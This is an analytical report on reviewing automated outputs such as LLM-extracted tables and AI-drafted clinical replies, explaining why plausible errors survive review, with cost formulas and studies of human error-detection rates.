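# Reviewing automated outputs: why the errors that are hardest to see often cost the most

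## What makes an error visible to a reviewer

Reviewing automated output means checking what a program has produced, such as a translation, a summary, computer code or a table of figures from other documents, before anybody relies on it. Optical character recognition, which turns the picture of a page into text, has been used to produce such tables for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used for this too, and can extract figures from documents that don't share a layout. How much a review achieves depends heavily on the kind of error, because a reviewer who skims removes only the errors that look wrong.

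In an invented example, an analyst wants to compare 100 companies and has a language model extract 20 numbers from each company's annual report: domestic sales, foreign sales, total sales, number of employees and six other items, each for two years. Of the 2,000 cells in the resulting table, 60 are blank or garbled, ten hold wrong values that look right, and 1,930 are correct. The analyst has four hours to review the table, or about seven seconds per cell. The proportions will differ in real tables.

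The analyst easily spots the sixty bad cells and fills them in from the reports. Ten other numbers in the table are still wrong, but the analyst does not know this because they look right. The sixty were visible errors, which a reader can notice from the output alone, such as a blank, a string of garbled characters or an impossible value. The ten are plausible errors, wrong values with the form and size that a correct value would have.

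A medical record can follow the expected format, have no gaps and contain values that fit together, and still be false. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* sorts the quality of such data into conformance, completeness and plausibility. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a literature review, defines conformance as whether a value follows the expected format, and plausibility as whether it could be true given the other values, as when a date of birth precedes a date of treatment. It defines correctness separately.

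### Visibility as a relation

Statisticians met the same problem in survey data. In *Problems with Inliers*, Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, contrasted outliers with inliers. An outlier is a value in the tail of a distribution, while an inlier is a wrong value in the interior, where most of the correct values lie. His simplest example is a Fahrenheit temperature in a record that should be in Celsius. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives the same two definitions in its glossary entry *Outlier* (2021).

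An inlier, a wrong value that lies among correct ones, can become visible when an analyst looks at the data differently. In one of Winkler's plots, several wrong values are mixed in with the right ones, but they stand apart when the same data are plotted against the previous year's figures. Another of his examples requires no new data. The wide scatter of the small companies hides a bad record from a large company, which may show up when the analyst looks at the large companies separately. In a third example, two records look ordinary against each of three variables taken singly, and only a weighted sum of the three sets them apart.

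Whether a reviewer notices an error depends on the information they have at hand as well as on the error itself. Suppose a company's report gives its sales abroad as 5,472, but an analyst's table has 5,742. The analyst scrolls past the error, but the bookkeeper who closed that company's accounts would notice it at once because they know the correct figure.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) classes as minor the mistakes that evaluators can immediately recognise and correct, such as misspellings. It also counts a misplaced digit among the mistakes clear enough to need no manual validation, presumably because the evaluator has a second copy of the value to compare. A reviewer who has only a table of extracted numbers can't make that comparison, so the same mistake looks plausible.

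Reviewers notice even a gap only if they expect something to be there. The analyst's table is a fixed grid, so a missing number leaves an empty cell. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that went through a table row by row and left out the row for "Oct 23". Leaving a row out of a list doesn't create a blank space that would show it is missing.

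A language model's tone also gives a reviewer little help in spotting errors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge and often admit ignorance there, while a language model states false answers as confidently as true ones. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, calls such systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. A table of numbers has no tone for a reviewer to judge.

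### Four levels of evidence

The information that can expose an error in extracted data comes from four places.

| Level of evidence | What the reviewer uses | An error that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | The cell and the heading above it | A blank, "5,4#2", or −40 employees |
| Other values in the output | Totals, neighbouring cells, other rows | Sales at home and abroad that do not add up to total sales |
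| The source | The document from which the value came | 5,742 where the report has 5,472 |
| Outside knowledge | Facts that are in neither the output nor the source | A count of heads under the heading "full-time equivalents", where the report gives no definition |

Official statisticians order their checks in a similar way. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020), written at Statistics Netherlands, ranks checks by the variety of information each one needs. It describes every value by four things: the type of object it belongs to, the particular object, the property and the time of observation. A check's level is the number of these four for which it needs more than one instance. The rule that an age cannot be negative has level zero because it needs only one value. The rule that employed persons must be 15 or older has level one because it needs two properties of the same person.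 A level-four rule needs several instances of all four.

*Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) sets out six levels of validation for European statistics. The lower levels check file format, missing data and agreement within a dataset, for instance that male and female inhabitants add up to total inhabitants. The higher levels compare the data with other datasets, then other data sources and finally other organisations, for instance to check that one country's declared exports to another match the imports the other declares. For the analyst, who has only a table and 100 reports, most of this would count as outside knowledge. None of the six levels compares a figure with the document it was copied from. Every cell in an extracted table comes from such a document, so this comparison deserves its own level.

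Three types of check use these levels. In a read-through, the reviewer reads the output without opening the source, relying mainly on each value itself and whatever they happen to notice about its neighbours. A consistency check tests values in the output against each other, for example parts against a total. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of check on government accounts, where columns must sum to the totals reported at higher levels, so a program can test an extraction by arithmetic. A source check compares a value in the output with the document or data it came from. No routine check covers outside knowledge, so the reviewer must already have it or ask someone who does.

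An error is "visible" here if a reader notices it by reading the output. A consistency check also uses only the output, but it can find errors that are not visible in this sense. An error that can be found only by adding up the figures has the form and size of a correct value, so it counts as plausible.

### Three kinds of plausible error

A digit transposition swaps two neighbouring digits, as in 5,742 for 5,472. The wrong number looks plausible, so it is easy to miss at a glance. Suppose it is a company's sales abroad, and sales at home were 3,100. The total in the company's report will be 8,572, but the two parts in the analyst's table will add up to 8,842. The analyst can then see that one of the three numbers is wrong, though not which, and only because the table includes a total. The number of employees may have no total to check it against. In either case, the analyst can find the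 error by checking the number against the matching cell in the report.

A misplaced value is a number that occurs in the source but belongs to another row, column, group or date. Suppose the language model has swapped the figures for sales at home and abroad. Their sum is still 8,572, so the addition that exposed the transposed digits doesn't reveal this error. Searching the report for 5,472 doesn't reveal it either, because the number is there and the model has only attached the wrong label to it. Van der Loo and de Jonge define a data point as a value paired with a key that identifies whose value it is and which property it describes, so a misplaced value is a real value paired with another data point's key.

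Yang and colleagues found errors of this kind in comparatively small language models given correctly formatted tables. In one case, the model gave "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", an entry from the column of organisations, as the name of an award, when the award was "Best Supporting Actress". Software that checks an extraction can miss these errors too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a language model passed deliberately swapped rows and columns as correct and supplied page numbers for them. A source check has to cover the labels as well as the number, or it will miss a misplaced value.

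An unstated assumption is a unit, scale or definition that the system supplied without showing it in the output. For example, if a company's report gives sales of 5,472 in thousands of dollars, and the analyst's table shows 5,472 under the heading "million dollars", the digits match but the table's value is a thousand times too large.

A reader can easily miss a figure's scale, such as thousands or millions, because it need not appear next to the number. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how companies present their accounts, and its *Form, order, and terminology* (2010) lets a company indicate the scale beneath the caption of a statement, at the top of the money columns, or at an appropriate point in the accompanying text. A reviewer who only compares individual cells may never see it.

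This error also shows that a check at a higher one of the four levels can miss something that a lower one would find. Comparing the figure with the source cell does not reveal the wrong scale. Neither does addition, since the sales at home, the sales abroad and the total are all off by the same factor. But suppose another column in the output shows that the company has 40 employees. Total sales of 8,572 million dollars would then mean about 214 million dollars per employee, and anyone who divides one column by the other will notice that this is implausible. At the true scale, the figure is about 214,000 dollars, which is unremarkable.

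Sometimes the source doesn't contain the information needed to check an output. A report may list "Employees: 40" without specifying whether that means people or full-time equivalents. If the model enters the 40 under "full-time equivalents", a reviewer who doesn't know how the company counts employees can't tell whether that is right by comparing the table with the report.

Assumptions need not concern units. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a collection of records on research papers, which a language model drafted and the human authors then verified. In one round of 372 checks on individual fields, they found 19 wrong values, all in the field for a dataset's origin. The system had entered "mixed" by default, but the papers' own descriptions pointed to "human" in 15 cases and "AI-generated" in four. "Mixed" was a valid answer, so the entries did not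 look wrong. The papers contained the correct information in this case, so checking the records against them was enough. Schneier and Sanders describe AI errors as occurring at seemingly random times, without clustering around topics. That description does not fit this case well, because all the errors were in one field, though a reader of any single record could not have seen the pattern.

### The cost of repair and the cost of reliance

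When a reviewer catches an error, somebody has to fix it. If a cell is blank, for example, the analyst opens a report, finds the number and types it in. A surviving error, one that is still in the output after review, can cause harm when somebody relies on it. A lender might lend to the wrong company, or other people might quote an incorrect average. How much the consequences of caught and surviving errors differ depends on how the number is used.

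Manufacturers have long accounted separately for the costs of defects found before and after the customer has the product. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, calls the first internal failure costs, such as scrap and rework, and the second external failure costs, such as returns and warranty claims. The inspector's time is a separate item, an appraisal cost. The scheme can also be applied to extracted data, but it has a gap there. Both kinds of failure cost concern defects that somebody finds, so if nobody doubts a wrong sales figure, its cost may never be recorded.

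In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar distinction into a benchmark for programs that turn documents into text and tables. An error that can mislead a reader, such as a wrong value on a form, is critical and must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100. An error that leaves a visible gap, such as a missing value under an intact caption, is major and must lower it by at least 5. Writing 1,250 as 1250 loses no points. The researchers present the ranking as expert judgment rather than measurement, and they work for LlamaIndex, which sells such software.

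A visible error can also become hidden after the review is over. If the analyst overlooks a blank, the next person to open the table can still see it and look the number up. But once a program has filled the blanks with zeros and computed an average, that person sees only a plausible average that is somewhat too low.

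## Deciding which errors deserve the checking time

The analyst with 2,000 cells and four hours can't compare every cell with a report, and so has to choose which errors to look for. A sensible choice takes account of what an error costs on average, given that the review may or may not find it. Call the detection rate d, the share of errors of a given kind that the review finds. Fixing an error costs c once the reviewer has found it, and an error that survives the review costs C. The expected cost of one error is then

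d·c + (1 − d)·C

The figures in this example are invented, like the table itself. Suppose that a repair takes two minutes of the analyst's time at $60 an hour, or $2, that a missed error costs $200 on average, and that a read-through finds 98% of the visible errors and 20% of the plausible ones. A visible error then costs an average of 0.98 × $2 + 0.02 × $200, or $5.96. A plausible error costs an average of 0.20 × $2 + 0.80 × $200, or $160.40.

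| | Visible errors | Plausible errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Surviving errors | 1.2 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Cost of repairs | $118 | $4 | $122 |
| Cost of surviving errors | $240 | $1,600 | $1,840 |
| Total cost | $358 | $1,604 | $1,962 |

Plausible errors make up 14% of the errors before review and 87% of those that remain after it. Even among visible errors, the one or two that the analyst misses cost more than repairing all the others.

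This ranking holds for a wide range of dollar amounts. With the same counts and detection rates, the ten plausible errors cost more than the sixty visible ones whenever a surviving error costs more than about eight times as much as a repair. If the read-through found 60% of the plausible errors instead of 20%, they would still cost $812. In practice, an analyst doesn't know the detection rate d or the number of plausible errors, but experiments have measured detection rates for some kinds of error, and the analyst can estimate how many errors remain by checking a sample.

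The formula also treats the damage from each error as separate, but if two wrong figures lead a lender to make the same bad loan, the second adds little to the loss. It leaves out the harm done when a reviewer changes a correct value to a wrong one.

### When the system improves

Suppose a new version of the language model makes five visible errors in the table instead of 60, but still makes ten plausible ones. The total number of errors falls by 79%, from 70 to 15. The number that survive review falls by 12%, from 9.2 to 8.1, and the expected cost falls by 17%.

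The analyst sees a much cleaner table and may decide it needs less attention. If the analyst then skims faster and catches only 5% of plausible errors instead of 20%, 9.6 errors remain, more than before the improvement. A vendor can therefore be right that a new version makes 79% fewer errors, while the customer still knows very little about the errors that will reach the finished work.

### Size, visibility and harm

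A larger error usually does more harm but is also easier to see, so the least visible errors are not always the most harmful. In the table below, again with invented figures, the correct value for a company's sales abroad is 5,472.

| Value in the output | Size of the error | Detection rate | Cost if missed | Expected loss from misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,477 | about 0.1% | 0.01 | $1 | $0.99 |
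| 6,019 | 10% | 0.10 | $100 | $90 |
| 54,720 | tenfold | 0.95 | $1,000 | $50 |

The last column, (1 − d)·C, leaves out the small cost of repairs. From the first row to the second, the harm grows a hundredfold while the chance of missing the error barely falls, from 99% to 90%. From the second row to the third, the harm grows only tenfold, while the chance of a miss falls by a factor of 18, from 90% to 5%. The expected loss is therefore highest in the second row, though it would be highest in the third if that error cost more than $1,800 when missed.

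Some very large errors are also hard to see, such as a figure in thousands of dollars labeled as millions. If a read-through found only one in ten such errors, and each missed error cost $1,000, the expected loss would be $900 per error, ten times that of the middling error in the table.

Language models may produce few errors that look absurd. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, John D. Cook calls their output "plausible by construction", because they predict which words are likely to come next. He writes that a model asked for the capital of Illinois might wrongly answer Chicago, but it wouldn't answer Seattle. This is only an illustration, and the sixty bad cells in the analyst's table would be a counterexample, but it suggests that a reviewer shouldn't count on a model's mistakes to look absurd.

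Many errors that nobody can see do no harm. Recording 1,204 employees instead of 1,205 makes no meaningful difference to the average for 100 companies. But if a grant is open only to companies with fewer than 250 employees, recording 249 instead of 251 can give the money to an ineligible company. The reviewer therefore has to know what the table will be used for before deciding what to check.

### Visible errors that take time to fix

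A repair cost of $2 is reasonable for a blank cell, but a person may have to rewrite most of the prose that a language model drafts. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this problem in replies to patients' online messages to their clinicians. They trained models on nearly all of 146,000 exchanges from a rural hospital system in the United States and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

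The test compares a model's draft with a reply a clinician wrote to the same message. A second language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. If it finds none, the clinician would have had to add that sentence. The clinician would have had to delete any text in the draft that remains unmatched. The researchers combine the two measures into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing the draft saves.

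The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about the themes clinicians usually cover, scored 0.26 on the 100 partly synthetic messages. Only 20% of its text matched the clinician's reply, and it covered 43% of what the clinician had written. Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend longer editing such drafts than writing a reply themselves.

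The study offers only indirect support for that, because the researchers didn't time anyone. Their score also counts differences of judgement and style as editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best model, so a low score need not mean the draft contains errors. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that his colleagues say the drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a physician who must change 75% of a draft may be better off starting over, and guesses that the share needing changes must fall below 30% before the benefit is substantial.

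High repair costs can reverse the ranking in the analyst's table. If a surviving error still cost $200, the sixty visible errors would cost more in total than the ten plausible ones once each repair cost more than about $24. The analyst would then gain more from a system that leaves fewer blanks than from a more careful review.

Some of the time clinicians spend editing also prevents much more serious mistakes. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. Her physician replaced this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft looked wrong, and a reader without medical training would probably have sent it.

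### When a source check pays

A source check takes more time than a read-through, so it needs to prevent enough loss to justify its price. Let e be the share of values that contain a plausible error, d₀ the detection rate of the read-through alone, and d₁ the detection rate when the reviewer also checks the source. The expected cost of errors per value is

e·[d₀·c + (1 − d₀)·C] without the source check, and

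e·[d₁·c + (1 − d₁)·C] with it.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of the check:

e·(d₁ − d₀)·(C − c)

The last factor is C − c rather than C because the analyst still has to repair each additional error the check finds. The check is worth doing if this product is greater than the cost of the check.

In the running example, ten of 2,000 values are plausible errors, so e is 0.5%. If a source check raises the detection rate from 20% to 90%, the gain is 0.7. With C − c at $198, the check is worth 0.005 × 0.7 × $198, or about $0.69 per value. At $60 an hour, that pays for about 42 seconds of the analyst's time. Checking every cell is worthwhile if the analyst can find a number in a report and compare it in 30 seconds, which costs $0.50.

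It would also take almost 17 hours, and the analyst has four, which should go to the 480 cells where a check is worth most. If a lender will base a decision on total sales, and a missed error there would cost $2,000, checking that column is worth about $7 per value. If a missed error in another column would cost $5, checking it is worth about a cent per value. The error rate matters just as much. In the research-paper records where the system had entered "mixed" by default, all 19 wrong values were in one field. A reviewer who finds two or three errors in the same column has reason to raise e for that column and check the rest of it.

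A weak check can be worth doing if it takes little time. It takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet to add each company's sales at home and abroad and compare the sum with its total sales, for all 100 companies. Even if this raised the detection rate by only 0.1, it would be worth about $59 across the 600 sales figures.

Cook recommends a simpler comparison, plotting the cost of an error against the cost of validation, or checking. He puts image generation where both are low, because an image only has to look right. Such an image therefore can't contain what this report calls a plausible error. Computer code could fall anywhere, depending on who generates it and what it is for. An experienced programmer can check code they could have written, but a non-programmer shouldn't generate code for a safety-critical system. Cook, whose consultancy sells this service, advises reducing one of the costs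 when both are high.

His two axes correspond to C and the effort a check takes. The formula also includes the error rate and how much the check improves detection, and either can change a decision based only on the first two. A laborious check may not be worth making on output that is almost never wrong, and even an easy check is worthless if it can't find the errors that occur.

### How the cost grows after acceptance

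So far C has been a fixed amount, but the cost of a surviving error can grow with time. If the analyst notices a wrong sales figure an hour after finishing the table, one cell needs correcting. After a week, somebody may have to correct an average, a chart and a report as well.

Errors can also build up when a language model repeatedly edits the same document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, which has 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task comes with its reverse. In one, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so a program can measure the damage without a separate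 reference answer. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, without correcting anything in between.

The researchers wrote a separate comparison for each field so that only changes of meaning would count. Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect a recipe's score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score considerably. By this measure, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Most of the models handled Python code with almost no loss.

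About 80% of the damage came from sudden drops, meaning round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. With GPT 5.4, 14% of the runs had such a drop within the first two edits, and 55% within 20. Someone who checked only the first result would usually have found it in good order and might have stopped checking. Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but made it wrong. The analyst's improved system similarly leaves fewer gaps but just as many plausible errors.

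Microsoft's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps. It reports a loss of roughly 19–34% for strong models and less than 1% for Python, and notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage with their own checks. Few people would ask a model to undo every edit, either, so the 25% doesn't translate directly into errors in ordinary work. Newer models probably do better, since the final score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

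The experiment is still a reason for reviewers to check early and keep the original. If the second edit changes 5,472 to 5,742 and nobody notices, the third edit starts from 5,742. Comparing the third version with the second will show no discrepancy, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by checking against the original. Correcting it may also mean repeating every later edit that used the number, so the work of fixing the error grows along with the harm of leaving it in place.

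Fabricated references in medical papers show that errors can pass review and reach print. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched 2.5 million medical papers for references to studies that don't exist, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

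The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes fake references that fit the paper's topic, name real researchers and give believable years. The researchers suspect language models but don't rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake reference, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

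Publishers have corrected few of the errors. The University of Eastern Finland reports that they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. According to CBS News, Topaz said that none of the mistakes had been corrected or retracted. These accounts don't quite match unless publishers took some other action on the remaining 45 or so papers. The same team later examined 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the team flagged references in 619 of them, and that publishers had retracted two of those 619. Two experts who reviewed a sample of 400 flagged references confirmed 85.8% as fabricated, so such counts include some false alarms.

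An error may go uncorrected even when the person it affects is well placed to get it fixed. In November 2025, a pharmaceutical journal published a paper that cited a non-existent article in *Nature* and credited it to a co-founder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. The journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

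Other authors may copy a fabricated reference. The University of Eastern Finland reports that other papers, including systematic reviews that inform medical care, have already cited some of the fakes. Correcting the first paper wouldn't correct the papers that cited the fake later. The audit doesn't show that any patient was harmed, and it doesn't estimate the cost of a fabricated reference.

We can at least use the formula to work out how much a fabricated reference in print would have to cost to justify a check. The audit found about one fabricated reference in every 24,000. If a check would catch all of them and nobody would notice them otherwise, checking is worthwhile when a fabricated reference in print costs more than 24,000 times as much as one check. That threshold is about $12,000 if a person spends $0.50 of their time looking up each title, and about $240 if a program does it for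 a cent. The higher rate of fabricated references in 2026 would lower both figures.

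## What a read-through catches and what it misses

The analyst's detection rates, 98% for visible errors and 20% for plausible ones, were invented, but several researchers have measured how many errors people find. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, lists the errors.

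| Error in the draft | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt medication name | The draft itself or, if the misspelling resembled another drug, the patient's medication list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | The current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message, read with medical knowledge |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, dismissed as a stomach bug | The message about the child, read with medical knowledge |

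According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without any edits, so at least four others per draft must have changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that took an edit as proof of review would have counted those edited drafts as properly checked.

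In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the four erroneous AI-generated drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy, 75% rated them safe to use and 70% rated them accurate. Most of the drafts were sound, and the researchers suggest this may have made the physicians less vigilant.

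The physicians had the patients' messages as well as the drafts, and the training to interpret both. They could have found the blood clot and the ketoacidosis by asking what each message called for, but only five of the 20 flagged the ketoacidosis. A reply about stomach viruses reads well when it isn't compared with the patient's message. The results show what physicians do when they can choose how to review, which may be closer to a read-through than to a source check.

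Twenty physicians and four errors are too few to establish which kind of error is hardest to find. The experiment also measured corrections, so a physician who noticed the misspelt drug name but thought it harmless would count as having missed it.

### Checking typed data against the original

People who type data from paper into a computer can check every value against the sheet. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, tested how much this helps. They randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods and had each student enter 30 data sheets containing six types of data. The single-entry group typed the data once. The visual-checking group also compared their typing with the sheets by eye. The double-entry group typed everything twice so that a computer could flag any differences between the two versions.

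Visual checking resulted in 2,958% more errors than double entry, or about 31 times as many. The ratio is so large partly because double entry leaves very few errors. If double entry left one wrong value in a table of 2,000 cells, visual checking would leave about 31 at that ratio, and more than 98% of the cells would still be correct.

Students who checked their work by eye did not do significantly better than those who used single entry with no check at all. With roughly 65 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one if checking by eye had removed most of the errors.

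The method suggests some reasons for this. A student who looks back and forth between the sheet and the screen can skip a cell without noticing, or feel that two numbers match without comparing every digit. The students were also checking their own work, and someone who misreads a figure while typing it may misread it again while checking. Double entry shares this last weakness, but the computer compares the two entries, so a lapse of attention doesn't hide a mismatch.

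The remaining errors affected the results the students calculated from the data. In the visual-checking group, 66% got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's questions agree with one another. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

A later experiment tested checking separately from typing. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues entered 20 data sheets with deliberate errors and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again much more accurate than the alternatives. Reading the data aloud without a partner was faster than double entry and often more accurate than reading aloud with one, but it beat silent visual checking for only one type of data.

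These experiments concern source checks, so opening the source doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. In the analyst's example, a source check raised the detection rate for plausible errors from 20% to 90%, which made it worth $0.69 per value. If the check raised the rate only to 40%, it would be worth about $0.20, or 12 seconds of the analyst's time. A check that takes 30 seconds would then cost more than it saves.

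### Proofreading

Proofreaders usually have only the text to work from. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that they find about 85% to 95% of spelling errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". A real-word error can look correct until the reader considers the rest of the sentence. A wrong sales figure in a table has no surrounding sentence that could reveal the error.

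The proofreading rates also cast doubt on the analyst's assumption that a read-through finds 98% of visible errors. If it found 90% of the sixty, six would survive and the expected cost of the visible errors would rise from $358 to $1,308, not far below the $1,604 for the plausible ones. Blank cells are probably easier to notice than misspelt words, and the analyst doesn't have to rely on noticing them, because a spreadsheet program can list every cell that is empty or contains something other than a number.

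### Searching a spreadsheet for errors

In many experiments, researchers have planted errors in spreadsheets and asked people to find them. Participants can usually see the formulas as well as the figures, so they can follow a calculation, but they often have no original document to check the figures against. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

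The average conceals large differences between kinds of error. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, give the results of a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson. He asked 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience to look for 15 planted errors, and he also tried 11 programs that flag suspicious cells. People found 37% of the errors on average and the programs 27%. These are some of the individual results:

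| Planted error | Detection rate, people | Detection rate, programs |
|---|---|---|
| A formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25 | 55% | 36% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| A number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

The typing error in the data is the closest match to the analyst's plausible errors. 32% of the participants found it, and none of the programs did. If the analyst found plausible errors at the same rate, the ten errors would cost about $1,366 instead of $1,604, so the invented rate of 20% was somewhat pessimistic. But one typing error in one experiment is weak evidence for a general rate.

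A spreadsheet's sum function may leave out a number stored as text. Most people miss this error because the number can look exactly like any other on the screen, but a simple program can catch it by checking the cell's type.

Planted errors may differ from those that people make by accident, so Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company. The students had made 97 errors in them. Other students checked the spreadsheets without knowing whether they contained any errors, and found 56% of the errors, about the same share as in the experiments with planted errors. They found 69% of the execution errors, where the builder had the right plan and typed it wrongly, but only 48% of the planning errors, where the builder had the wrong plan and a correctly typed formula could look normal.

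The two programs in that study flagged the errors in only five of 970 opportunities, so a clean report from a general-purpose checker is little evidence that the figures are right. This doesn't mean software is useless, because the researchers tested only the programs' automatic flags and most of the errors were planning errors.

### What reviewers expect to find

Reviewers' instructions can matter as much as how visible an error is. In 2006, Howe and Simkin gave 228 students a spreadsheet with planted errors and warned them that it might contain spelling and other clerical mistakes. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid gave a nearly identical spreadsheet to 34 accounting and finance students and 13 professionals, mostly accountants, but did not include that warning. The table gives detection rates for the first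 experiment and the share of errors corrected for the second.

| Type of error | 228 students, with the warning | 34 students, without it | 13 professionals, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 66% | 11% | 17% |
| Violation of a company rule | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Data entry, such as a negative value or a number entered as text | 72% | 63% | 68% |
| Formula | 54% | 63% | 79% |

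The professionals corrected only 17% of the clerical errors, even though clerical errors such as misspellings are visible. Most of them thought such errors irrelevant, so they may have seen some and left them alone. They did best on rule violations, where their instructions told them exactly what to test. One rule, for example, allowed overtime pay only for employees with codes B or C, so they could compare each payment with the rule instead of waiting for something to look wrong.

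Experience didn't help with every error. One formula was meant to warn when costs exceeded 70,000, but it used 7,000 as the limit. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students, even though the correct limit appeared in instructions on the spreadsheet. The professionals who fixed it spent an average of 14 seconds on their first visit to the cell and 12 on their second, while those who missed it spent slightly less. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

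In the analyst's invented figures, tenfold errors like this one count as easy to spot. A sales figure ten times too large may stand out from the figures around it, but a limit inside a formula has no similar figures nearby to compare it with, so a reader who doesn't know the limit has no reason to prefer 70,000 to 7,000.

Reviewers who found an error also didn't always fix it correctly. Another formula referred to the wrong cell and multiplied the result by four, although the correct cell already held a yearly figure. Of the professionals, 38% corrected the formula, while 46% noticed a problem but left the formula wrong. Two thirds of the latter group noticed the wrong cell reference but missed the multiplication. The analyst could make a similar mistake by correcting a digit in a sales figure but overlooking that the figure is in thousands.

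### Speed and coverage

Bishop and McDaid's software also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. Participants who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and differences in coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number corrected. This doesn't prove that selecting more cells causes people to find more errors, since careful people may do both. But a reviewer who skims passes over many cells and can't find the errors in them.

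Hurried reviewers also find fewer errors in the material they cover. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls, cites a comparison in which hurried code reviewers found errors in 1.3% of lines, while unhurried ones found errors in 2.0%. It also cites a proofreading experiment in which faster readers found a substantially smaller share of spelling errors.

Aurigemma and Panko put the practical limit for inspecting code at 100 to 200 lines an hour, or 18 to 36 seconds per line. At faster rates, detection falls rapidly. The analyst has about seven seconds per cell. A cell may take less time to read than a line of code, but the analyst also has to know what value should be there.

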